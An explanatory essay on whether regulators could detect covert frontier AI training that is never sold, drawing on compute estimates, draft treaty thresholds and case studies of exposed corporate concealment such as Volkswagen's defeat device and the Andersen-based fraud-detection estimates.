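# Detecting covert AI training when the model is never sold

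## What covert AI training is, and the difference between hiding a product and hiding production

In covert AI training, a developer trains a model that the rules forbid or require it to declare, and hides the work from the people who enforce those rules. The worry is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Outsiders can examine such a model if the company sells it, but not if the company keeps it to itself, and how anyone would then discover the training is an open question.

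### What a training run needs and what it yields

An AI model of this kind is a very large network of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight, and training means repeatedly adjusting the weights until the network's output improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, they pass billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding good answers, which takes less computation and more human labour. A training run is the whole period of computation that produces a model, and "compute" means the chips and computation used to train or run a model.

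Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI trained in Memphis, Tennessee, and released in 2025, gives a sense of the scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours of work on Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. A hundred thousand of these chips would need a little over 100 days to do that work. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI doubled that figure to allow for the other hardware around the chips, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and then took three quarters of the result, because a cluster in training draws less than its peak. The total is 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or a steady draw of roughly 125 megawatts over 100 days. The estimated cost is about $490 million. These estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figures may differ a good deal.

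Grok 4 is also an old example. Training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year and training cost about 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). On that trend, a run equally close to the frontier one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

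Unlike the other inputs, duration has a practical limit. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months is probably not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later ends up ahead. A company training secretly on fewer chips might accept a longer run, but anyone trying to catch a normal run in progress has only months to do so.

The work also needs people with rare skills. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter for frontier development.

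Covert training may not need a new building, or even chips that the developer owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A run the size of Grok 4's would have used about 6% of that capacity for 100 days. A large developer could therefore fit a secret run in among its ordinary work.

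Training produces a file containing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that are mostly weights. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the download was 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Moonshot chose to publish, but anyone with such a file and enough chips to run it can use the model without showing it to others. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term "internal deployment" for such use when it is confined to the organisation that made the model.

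### When secret training breaks a rule

Training is covert here when the developer hides a run that a rule bans, requires a licence for or requires the developer to declare. Secrecy alone breaks no rule, and a developer that keeps quiet about a model before launch is doing what most companies do with new products.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the count measures a run's total computation.) According to the draft, sixteen H100s reach the monitoring threshold in about a week. The ban threshold is a hundred times higher, so 100 H100s would reach it in about sixteen weeks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times that much computation.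 Grok 4 used roughly 900 times as many chip-hours as a run at the ban threshold.

Licensing rules let a run go ahead once an authority has approved it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four include approval before training, and five include reporting of compute use, which is a form of declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of a declaration rule, under which developers would have to disclose every frontier model, the compute that went into it and its test results. Under such a rule, the training is lawful and only failing to declare it is an offence. Developers should also have less reason to hide a run than they would under a ban, because declaring it means giving up some secrecy and perhaps inviting scrutiny, whereas admitting to a banned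 run means losing the model.

Baker and colleagues' framework implies three ways a company can secretly break any rule on AI training. It can declare a training run but misdescribe it. It can leave the run out of its account of a known data centre's activity. Or it can train on chips whose location the enforcers do not know.

The difficulty of detecting covert training probably depends more on where the rule sets its threshold than on the rule's legal form. Hiding 100 chips is much easier than hiding 100,000, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the threshold falls. Detection also gets harder over time as better methods reduce the compute that training requires. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, with a range from two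 to six. If that continued, a developer could match Grok 4 two years later with about 27 million H100-hours instead of 246 million. A treaty that also restricted research would slow this progress, but research is harder to police than training. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Covert research is a separate problem from covert training, which has a substantial physical footprint when the model is a frontier one.

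Scher distinguishes three types of possible violator: states running secret projects, established AI organisations, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. The absence of a product matters mainly when the violator is a company. A secret government programme would have sold nothing anyway, and the history of corporate fraud is not a useful guide to whether it would be exposed. Lone researchers mostly lack the chips for a frontier run. Companies have the chips and normally earn money by selling access to their models, and there is a long record of other companies getting caught. The five developers whose compute Epoch AI tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) are all companies or parts of companies. Other firms could also be violators, since Epoch AI reports that firms outside the top laboratories use much of the world's AI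 compute.

### Concealed products and concealed production

Corporate violations differ in where the evidence ends up, and one can sort them by asking whether anything leaves the company and, if so, whether it carries evidence of the violation. There are three possible results:

- **A product that carries the evidence.** Volkswagen's diesel cars gave off their excess pollution on the road, where outsiders could measure it.
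- **A product that does not carry the evidence.** Timber from an illegally cleared forest can look and test the same as legal timber.
- **No product at all.** The company keeps what it made, or made nothing that it could sell.

A *concealed product* is a violation that leaves evidence in or with something the company sells or releases. *Concealed production* is a violation that leaves evidence only where the work happens, either because the company sells nothing or because what it sells does not show the violation.

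Trade lawyers know the timber problem well. For decades they have argued over whether a country may treat imports differently because of "non-product-related" production methods, which Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) defines as methods that leave no physical trace in the product. Pinder gives the example of green steel, which is made with lower emissions than ordinary steel but is physically indistinguishable from it. An official can't learn how a mill made a beam by testing the beam, and has to find out about the mill instead.

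For AI models, the answer to the second question depends on the rule. If a law requires models to refuse to help with biological weapons, anyone with access to a model on sale can test it by asking for such help. If the law instead forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the model's abilities may suggest that its developer exceeded the limit, but they don't measure the compute used, and the company could credit better methods. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that outsiders may need to know a model's training history as well as its behaviour. The same model on sale can therefore be a concealed product under one law and a case of concealed production under another.

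Some situations fall between these cases. A company might keep its secret model and sell a smaller one trained on the secret model's outputs, a technique called distillation. It is unclear whether the smaller model would carry usable evidence of the secret one. A company might also sell what the model makes, such as software or designs, but never the model itself. Or it might hold a model back for a year and then release it, in which case outsiders would have a good deal to test, but only after the release.

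### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument that covert training may be harder to catch than ordinary corporate wrongdoing runs as follows.

1. Many corporate concealments came to light because outsiders obtained the product and tested it.
2. This route to exposure works only if outsiders have the product in their hands.
3. A company that covertly trains a frontier model may never sell or release it.
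4. So a route to exposure that worked against companies in the past may be missing for covert training.
5. So the record of companies getting caught may overstate the chance of catching covert training.

Step 1 is a historical claim that can be checked by taking a set of known violations and counting how many were exposed by each source. The word "many" matters a great deal here, because losing the product hinders detection much more if outside testing exposed a large share of the violations than if employees and routine inspections exposed nearly all of them.

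Step 2 is nearly true by definition, though "in their hands" covers free releases, trials with a few customers and stolen copies as well as sales. Baker and colleagues assume the consequence when they warn that checks on public AI products would miss violations that are not public.

Step 3 is a forecast about what companies would do, so the evidence for it can only be indirect. A company that has spent half a billion dollars or more on a training run needs some return, and selling access is the usual way to get one, which counts against the forecast. But a company that offered a banned model for sale would reveal its own offence. Kwon and Casper also argue that internal uses, such as speeding up AI research, can give a company an advantage too valuable to forgo. The claim is only that a company "may" never sell, which looks safe, though how often that would happen is much less certain.

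Step 4 follows from the first three. Step 5 also requires the assumption that no other route to exposure works better against AI training than it did against ordinary fraud. That assumption could well be false, since AI training can need 125 megawatts of electricity and few frauds do. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed the necessary hardware, which they have not yet done.

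The record contains only the violations that somebody discovered, which would also be a problem if every covertly trained model went on sale. Nobody knows how many companies committed violations that were never discovered, so a list of scandals, however long, cannot by itself give the chance that a given violation will be discovered. This bias and the missing product both make the record look more reassuring than it should.

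Evidence can therefore bear only on steps 1 and 3 and the hidden assumption in step 5. The evidence on that assumption concerns four possible substitutes for the product: traces of the model's use, physical traces of training, insiders, and laws that apply before any sale.

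## How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a concealed product, and their exposure is unusually well documented. The team that ran the road tests published its data, computer scientists later analyzed the engine software, and in 2017 Volkswagen agreed to a detailed statement of facts in its plea agreement with the US Justice Department.

### What the software did

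A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues its own certificate. To get them, the carmaker puts the car through official tests and submits the results. The car follows a published schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The main US schedule lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. A fixed schedule makes the results comparable, but every manufacturer also knows in advance exactly what a test looks like.

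In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a two-litre diesel for the US market, where tighter limits on nitrogen oxides, pollutants that help form smog, were about to take effect. Their managers concluded that no engine they could build would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. One difficulty was that feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but creates more soot, which clogs the soot filter. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles when the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen's engineers borrowed software from Audi, a subsidiary, that kept the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road. US law calls this a defeat device and forbids it.

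Contag and colleagues worked out from the code how the software detected a test. The software treated each trip as a test at first, and continually compared the distance travelled with stored upper and lower bounds for up to seven test schedules. The distance stayed within at least one pair of bounds when the car was on rollers, but in ordinary traffic it eventually fell outside all of them, and the software switched to the dirtier settings. The software's documentation called this check the "acoustic condition", a name that suggested it concerned engine noise. Of 926 versions of engine software that the researchers examined, 406 contained a potential defeat device. They had downloaded many of these versions from Volkswagen's own repair website, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests* (2017), and others from forums for car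 enthusiasts.

### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that supplies research to environmental regulators, commissioned the road tests. Researchers in Europe had found diesel cars emitting, on average, four to seven times the legal limit on the road. The ICCT expected American diesels to do better because US limits were stricter and US regulators stronger. John German, a senior fellow there, told LSA, his former college at the University of Michigan, that the council wanted to use clean American results to influence the European market.

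The council asked for proposals in November 2012 and hired a team at West Virginia University for $69,387, according to Thiruvengadam in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*. The team used a portable emissions measurement system, a scaled-down version of laboratory equipment that rides in the car and samples gas from the tailpipe. The mass of each pollutant divided by the distance driven can be compared with the legal limit. The equipment weighed about 150 kilograms in each Volkswagen. Daniel Carder, who led the team, told Kimball (2015), in *The research team that caught Volkswagen*, that two people needed eight hours to install it. He also said that nobody had yet reported such measurements for diesel passenger cars in the United States.

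In spring 2013, the team drove three cars over five Californian routes, which included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. CARB tested the two Volkswagens on the rollers in its own laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | On the rollers | On the road |
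|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | A little over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road |

On these figures, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Different driving conditions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The route through downtown Los Angeles closely followed the one engineers had used to devise the official US test schedule, and the Jetta still emitted at least 15 times the limit there. The road tests also began with warm engines, which normally run cleaner than cold ones. Neither car showed a fault code, and the team checked its portable instruments against the laboratory's.

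A gentler test might have missed the problem in the Passat. The team also drove that car almost 4,000 kilometres, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on.

The researchers had found an anomaly, but Carder told Kimball that they couldn't tell whether deliberate manipulation or a technical failure had caused it. People on the project suspected cheating, according to MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat*, but would not accuse a company without being certain. Thompson and colleagues left the makes of the cars out of their report and warned against generalising from three vehicles. Thiruvengadam, who was on the team, later said that the university "did not find any defeat devices".

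### From the anomaly to the admission

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014, and in May the ICCT sent the results to the company, CARB and the EPA. Thiruvengadam reproduces an email in which Oliver Schmidt, who oversaw Volkswagen's environmental compliance in the US, wrote that the company should first decide whether it was honest, and that "if we are not honest, everything stays as it is."

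Volkswagen's managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, as the company admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department. CARB ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly detailed questions. In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues caused the difference. In December, the company announced a recall and assured the regulators that new software would solve the problem. CARB obtained some of the recalled cars in May 2015 and tested them again. German told LSA that they were cleaner than before but still over the limit.

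The recall may have improved the defeat device. In about 2012, some cars had developed hardware faults, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the software was straining the exhaust system by staying in test mode during ordinary driving. They changed it so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check for steering wheel movement, because the wheel stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed this change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that an update in about 2014 was meant to improve the vehicles. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in Passat software dated 3 December 2014, the month of the recall.

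A threat to its sales finally led Volkswagen to admit what it had done. By July 2015, regulators were warning that they might not certify the 2016 models. On 18 August, managers approved a script for continuing to hide the cheating from CARB at a meeting the next day. At that meeting, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. A senior manager formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

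Volkswagen had sold cars with the software in the United States since 2009, so the software went undiscovered for about six years. For roughly the first four, nobody measured the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen's admission came two years and four months after the road tests. At this pace, a forbidden training run would end long before anyone exposed it.

### What insiders knew

Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software long before the road tests, and some of them objected. In autumn 2006, engineers backed by their immediate supervisors questioned whether it was proper to use it. They took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. After hearing an explanation of the software's purpose that November, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. A heated meeting in October 2007 ended with the same decision. When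 engineers explained the software to two senior managers in July 2012, each manager told them to destroy the document they had used. Some employees also raised concerns about the steering check, but a manager approved it in April 2013.

People outside Volkswagen also knew about the software. An engineering firm in Berlin, half owned by Volkswagen, helped create it. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, had written the code.

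Yet the employee who spoke out on 19 August 2015 was the first to tell US regulators, according to the statement of facts in the Justice Department agreement. That was almost nine years after the November 2006 meeting. The employees who objected had taken their concerns to managers, who overruled them.

The order of events suggests that outside evidence prompted the disclosure. By August 2015, CARB had its own measurements, had rejected a series of explanations and was holding up the next year's cars. But an insider revealed that the unexplained emissions were the result of deception, and CARB might otherwise have kept refusing certificates without learning the cause. Anyone counting how often companies are caught through their products has to decide how to classify this case. It seems fair to credit the road tests with starting the exposure and the employee with speeding it up.

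Shortly before Volkswagen admitted cheating, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. The company later recovered many of them, but the deletions could not have hidden the cheating, because there was also evidence in several hundred thousand cars that belonged to other people. If a developer trained a model in secret and never sold it, files like these might be most of the evidence.

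### Other engines and other manufacturers

Once the regulators knew what to look for, they found forbidden software in more of Volkswagen's cars. After the company's admission, CARB notified carmakers that it would use enhanced tests on diesel cars. In a letter to Volkswagen that November, CARB (2015) said it had applied new screening tests to cars with the group's larger, three-litre diesel engine, which Audi had developed. The EPA issued a second notice of violation the same day. Volkswagen at first denied that the engine contained any forbidden software, but Audi admitted within three weeks that it did.

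Fiat Chrysler is another documented example. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five of its Jeep and Ram diesels from the 2014 and 2015 model years, on the rollers and on the road. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), which appears to describe the same study, reports average road emissions of 3 to 20 times the standard.

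High readings alone don't prove that a defeat device exists, but there is also evidence in the code of one of Fiat Chrysler's European models, the Fiat 500X. After road tests led to an official investigation of the company in Europe, Contag and colleagues examined the car's software and found a simple timer. Once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test lasts, the system that removes nitrogen oxides began to clean itself less often, which made it less effective. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published their findings.

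### What the exposure depended on

The Volkswagen case suggests five conditions for exposing a violation through the product. One case can't prove that all five are always necessary, but it gives some idea of what would have gone wrong without each.

1. **Outsiders could lawfully obtain the product.** The team rented two of its cars and got the third from a private owner, and CARB could later retest cars that Volkswagen had already recalled. None of this required the company's consent. If Volkswagen had controlled access, it could have refused, or supplied specially prepared cars. Access also made the choice of car flexible. The council had first picked a Mercedes, but the rental agency sold it before the tests began.

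2. **The violation changed something that outsiders could measure.** Nitrogen oxides come out of the tailpipe wherever the car goes, and portable instruments can detect them. West Virginia University had developed the first mobile system for diesel engines in the late 1990s, for work on heavy vehicles, according to WVU Today. Without such equipment, the only evidence would have come from the rollers, where the cars passed. Even the official US checks on used passenger cars took place on rollers, so repeating them more often would not have helped.

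3. **Testers had something to compare the result with.** The legal limit was an imperfect yardstick, because no US rule required passenger cars to meet it in road tests, and diesels often pollute more on hills or under hard acceleration. Volkswagen used this uncertainty when it blamed driving patterns. The BMW made that excuse less believable, since it had met the limit on four of the same five routes. Europe shows what can happen without a clear limit and clean rivals. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the limit on the road. The makers claimed that legal exemptions covered their software, and the findings caused much less of an outcry, as LSA reported.

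4. **The tester did not answer to the maker.** Volkswagen's own test results had won it certificates year after year. The West Virginia laboratory did take money from industry as well as from government, but Volkswagen had no power to stop this study or keep its results private. Had the company commissioned the same measurements, its managers could have buried them, as they did the engineers' document in 2012.

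5. **A regulator could compel an answer.** The university had no power to demand an explanation, and Volkswagen gave false ones for more than a year. CARB and the EPA could refuse to let it sell its next models. This power was not enough without independent measurements, as the three-litre engine shows. In January 2015, CARB withheld approval of the 2016 cars with that engine until Audi confirmed that they didn't share the problem. Audi employees falsely assured CARB of this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. It took the new screening tests that autumn to expose them.

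The fifth condition depends on sales almost as much as the first does. The threat to withhold a certificate worked because Volkswagen wanted to sell its 2016 cars. A company that trains a model only for its own use has no launch for a regulator to block, so the regulator can lose its leverage as well as the evidence.

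## How often the product gives the company away

The argument about covert training assumes that outsiders exposed many corporate violations by testing what the company sold. Volkswagen is only one example, and there seems to be no count of how often this happens. The best available evidence is a handful of other well-documented scandals and a large study of who exposes fraud at American companies, which is a slightly different question.

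### Five scandals

Every violation in this table involved a product or service that the public could buy. These are famous, well-documented cases, not a random sample, so they can show that the product is sometimes what first exposes the violation, but not how often.

| Case | What first revealed the violation | Who found it | Time on sale by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | A wrecked car, then a comparison of old and new switches | A police officer and university researchers, then a lawyer and an expert suing GM | Over four years, then over ten |
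| Melamine in Chinese milk | Kidney stones in babies | Parents, then the press | Unknown, but about nine months after the first complaints |
| Horsemeat in European beef products | DNA tests on burgers from shops | Ireland's food regulator | Unknown |
| Ranbaxy's drug data | An internal review of company records | An executive who left and went to the regulator | Several years for some drugs |
| Theranos blood tests | Staff concerns about inaccurate results | Laboratory employees, then a newspaper | About six months at the first complaint to a regulator, two years when the public heard |

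General Motors (GM) began selling the faulty ignition switch in 2002, in the Saturn Ion, and later fitted it to the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. The key turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have helped to stop an airbag from inflating. According to a statement of facts that GM admitted, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), outsiders spotted the danger years before GM's investigators did.

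Customers complained about stalling almost immediately. In June 2005, GM publicly acknowledged that a driver could switch off a Cobalt by accident, but told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue. In February 2007, a police officer reported on a Wisconsin crash that had killed two teenagers in a Cobalt, and noted that the key appeared to have been in the "accessory" position, preventing the airbags from deploying. An Indiana University report on the crash suggested the same that April. GM traced the failures to the switch only in spring 2012, and then took about 20 months to tell its regulator. Prosecutors charged it with concealment only for that delay. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas, who had led an investigation for GM, told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers who looked into the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 had not understood that turning the key disabled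 the airbags. So for much of the time, the cars carried evidence of a danger that GM had not understood.

The switches also exposed a change that GM's records helped to hide. In April 2006, the engineer in charge of the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without opening them. Valukas blamed this for years of confusion among GM's investigators, who could not see why newer Cobalts had such a different accident record. When one of them asked the engineer in 2012 what had changed, he denied that anything relevant had. On 29 April 2013, a lawyer suing GM over a death in Georgia showed him X-rays of an older and a newer switch, which plainly differed in the length of one part. He still denied knowing of a change, but he took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. GM recalled the first 700,000 or so cars the following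 February. The lawyer also had a GM service bulletin about the switch and could question the engineer under oath, but the switches were the only source of evidence that did not depend on GM's honesty or its filing.

Common tests for protein in milk measure nitrogen, so adding melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, can make watered-down milk pass, much as Volkswagen's cars passed their tests. The problem was discovered because babies fell ill. *The Melamine Incident*, a review of the case, says the first known complaints to companies, about babies with discoloured urine, came in December 2007, and the first death was on 1 May 2008. On 9 September 2008, the *Shanghai Daily* reported that 14 infants who had drunk the same brand of formula had kidney stones. Investigators then found melamine in formula from 22 manufacturers. A product can evidently harm people for months before the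 public learns why, particularly if the complaints go to the company that made it.

The Food Safety Authority of Ireland found the horsemeat through a small survey of whether meat products matched their labels, without anyone having to fall ill. The health minister told Dáil Éireann (2013), the lower house of the Irish parliament, that the survey was part of routine monitoring. The authority's announcement, *FSAI survey finds horse DNA in some beef burger products* (2013), lists burgers, beef meals and salami from ordinary shops. The Food Standards Agency's *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (2013) reports that 10 of 27 burger products contained horse DNA. Nine had only very low levels, but horse made up about 29% of the meat in the tenth, a Tesco burger.

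More than 23 European Union countries were soon involved. *Food watchdog alive to fraud in supply chain*, an Irish Times article by the Irish regulator, maintained that nobody had been aware of the adulteration before the Irish tests. Some people in the supply chain must have known, so presumably none of them had told the authorities. If so, the product exposed a violation that insiders had kept quiet about. The discovery also led to regular testing. According to *Statement by Minister Simon Coveney TD on Departments report into mislabelling*, officials agreed a protocol with meat processors, retailers and caterers for checking beef products for horse DNA.

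An insider exposed Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In 2004, a manager asked Dinesh Thakur, an executive there, to check the data behind the company's drug applications, and Thakur found that much of it was false or missing. He resigned in 2005 and contacted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspected one of the factories in early 2006. In 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The company admitted running shelf-life tests on some drugs weeks or months after the dates it had reported to the FDA, and running tests meant to be months apart on the same day or within a few days of each other.

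When the FDA publicly accused Ranbaxy in 2009 of falsifying data, it said it had no evidence that the drugs on sale failed their quality specifications. Pharmacies across America stocked the pills, but this still counts as largely concealed production, because a pill does not show when its batch was tested.

Theranos is harder to classify, because its product did carry the evidence. The company claimed it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger, and began selling the tests in Walgreens pharmacies in autumn 2013. In early 2014, an employee, Tyler Shultz, complained to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name. Another, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal regulator in September 2015, and later testified at the trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that quality checks had repeatedly failed. The *Wall Street Journal*'s first exposé, published in October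 2015, relied on former employees.

Outsiders could have found the problem by sending the same person's blood to two laboratories. A team at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York ran a similar test on 60 healthy volunteers in July 2015, and found that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as its competitors. But the team published this in March 2016, five months after the newspaper story. Ordinary patients had little reason to pay for the same test twice, and a surprising result seems to reflect the patient's health rather than a laboratory error.

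### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) tried to identify who exposed each known fraud at a large US company between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 class-action lawsuits by shareholders. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when bad news lowers a company's share price, so the list should include nearly every important fraud that became public. They kept US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. After a few more exclusions, they had 216 cases. Strictly speaking, these are allegations, because companies almost always settle such suits without admitting anything.

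For each case, "Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" searched news reports, about 800 articles on average, and credited whoever started the chain of events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, it credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. By the same rule, the road tests would get the credit for exposing Volkswagen.

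In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's management or board revealed the fraud, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The September 2009 manuscript by Dyck and colleagues, written shortly before publication, divides the other 152 cases as follows:

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% |
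| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

Employees had the largest share, but only by a small margin. They also led in the 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues, which gave somewhat different figures: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC. The employees' true share may be higher, because the economists could not rule out that staff had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts.

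These shares also depend on the law. In health care, many frauds are against the government, and an employee who reports one can claim 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Without a financial reward, employees usually lose by speaking out. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the company allegedly fired the employee, forced them out or significantly changed their job.

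The study sorts cases by who found the fraud, not by what evidence they used, so the 5% for clients and competitors is not the share of frauds that products exposed. It credits regulators with a discovery whether they tested a faulty drug or read the company's files. More importantly, most of these frauds were financial. In 58% of the 152 cases, the company had to correct its accounts or deal with a similar accounting problem, and no customer could have discovered a false revenue figure by examining what the company sold. The sample does include other misconduct that companies hid from shareholders, such as price-fixing at the auction house Sotheby's. But the study is mainly evidence that many different people expose violations when the product is of little help.

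### The frauds that nobody found

Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their sample, like any list of scandals, leaves out frauds that nobody caught. It also leaves out frauds that companies stopped so early that the public never heard of them.

A made-up example shows how such a list can mislead. Suppose 100 companies sell products that carry evidence of a violation, and outsiders expose half of them. Another 500 companies commit violations that leave no trace in a product, and insiders expose a tenth of those. The public record would contain 50 scandals of each kind. Companies whose products carried the evidence were five times as likely to be caught, but anyone who only counted the scandals would conclude that the two kinds of concealment were equally risky.

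*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much financial fraud goes undetected by looking at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and collapsed soon after it. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen and now needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to check the books carefully, and journalists and short sellers were looking for similar frauds at the same companies. If former Andersen clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, ordinary scrutiny would have missed any extra fraud that surfaced among them.

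The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. To turn the comparison into an estimate, they assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the extra scrutiny had exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients. The proportion of fraud that normally gets caught is then:

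*share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught*

For instance, if 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former Andersen clients were caught, ordinary scrutiny would be finding one fraud in three. The actual ratio ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on how the economists defined fraud. Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines corrections to company accounts with securities frauds that auditors had helped to expose, the two measures that new auditors were best placed to uncover. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, so the true proportion was probably around 10%.

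The assumption that the two groups were equally honest looks reasonable, because before the collapse Andersen's clients scored no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud. The collapse also doesn't seem to have merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If it had, the other companies should have had more frauds exposed over the next two years, as ordinary scrutiny caught up, and they did not. The other assumption is surely too strong, because some former Andersen clients must have kept their frauds hidden, so a third is an upper estimate of the chance of detection. The economists cite for comparison a different model, by Zakolyukina, in which the chance of detection is only 6% for manipulated accounts.

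These figures don't apply directly to covert training, because they describe financial fraud at large listed companies, which auditors, analysts and short sellers already watch. Still, it's encouraging that closer scrutiny roughly tripled the amount of fraud exposed without anyone testing a product. Auditors could look more closely because the law already required companies to open their books.

### Whether products start an exposure or confirm one

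The premise that many concealments came to light through products holds in a weak form. Several important ones did, including some that no insider had reported to the authorities. But nobody knows whether these cases make up a large share of all exposures, let alone of all violations, and the product usually plays little part in exposing financial fraud.

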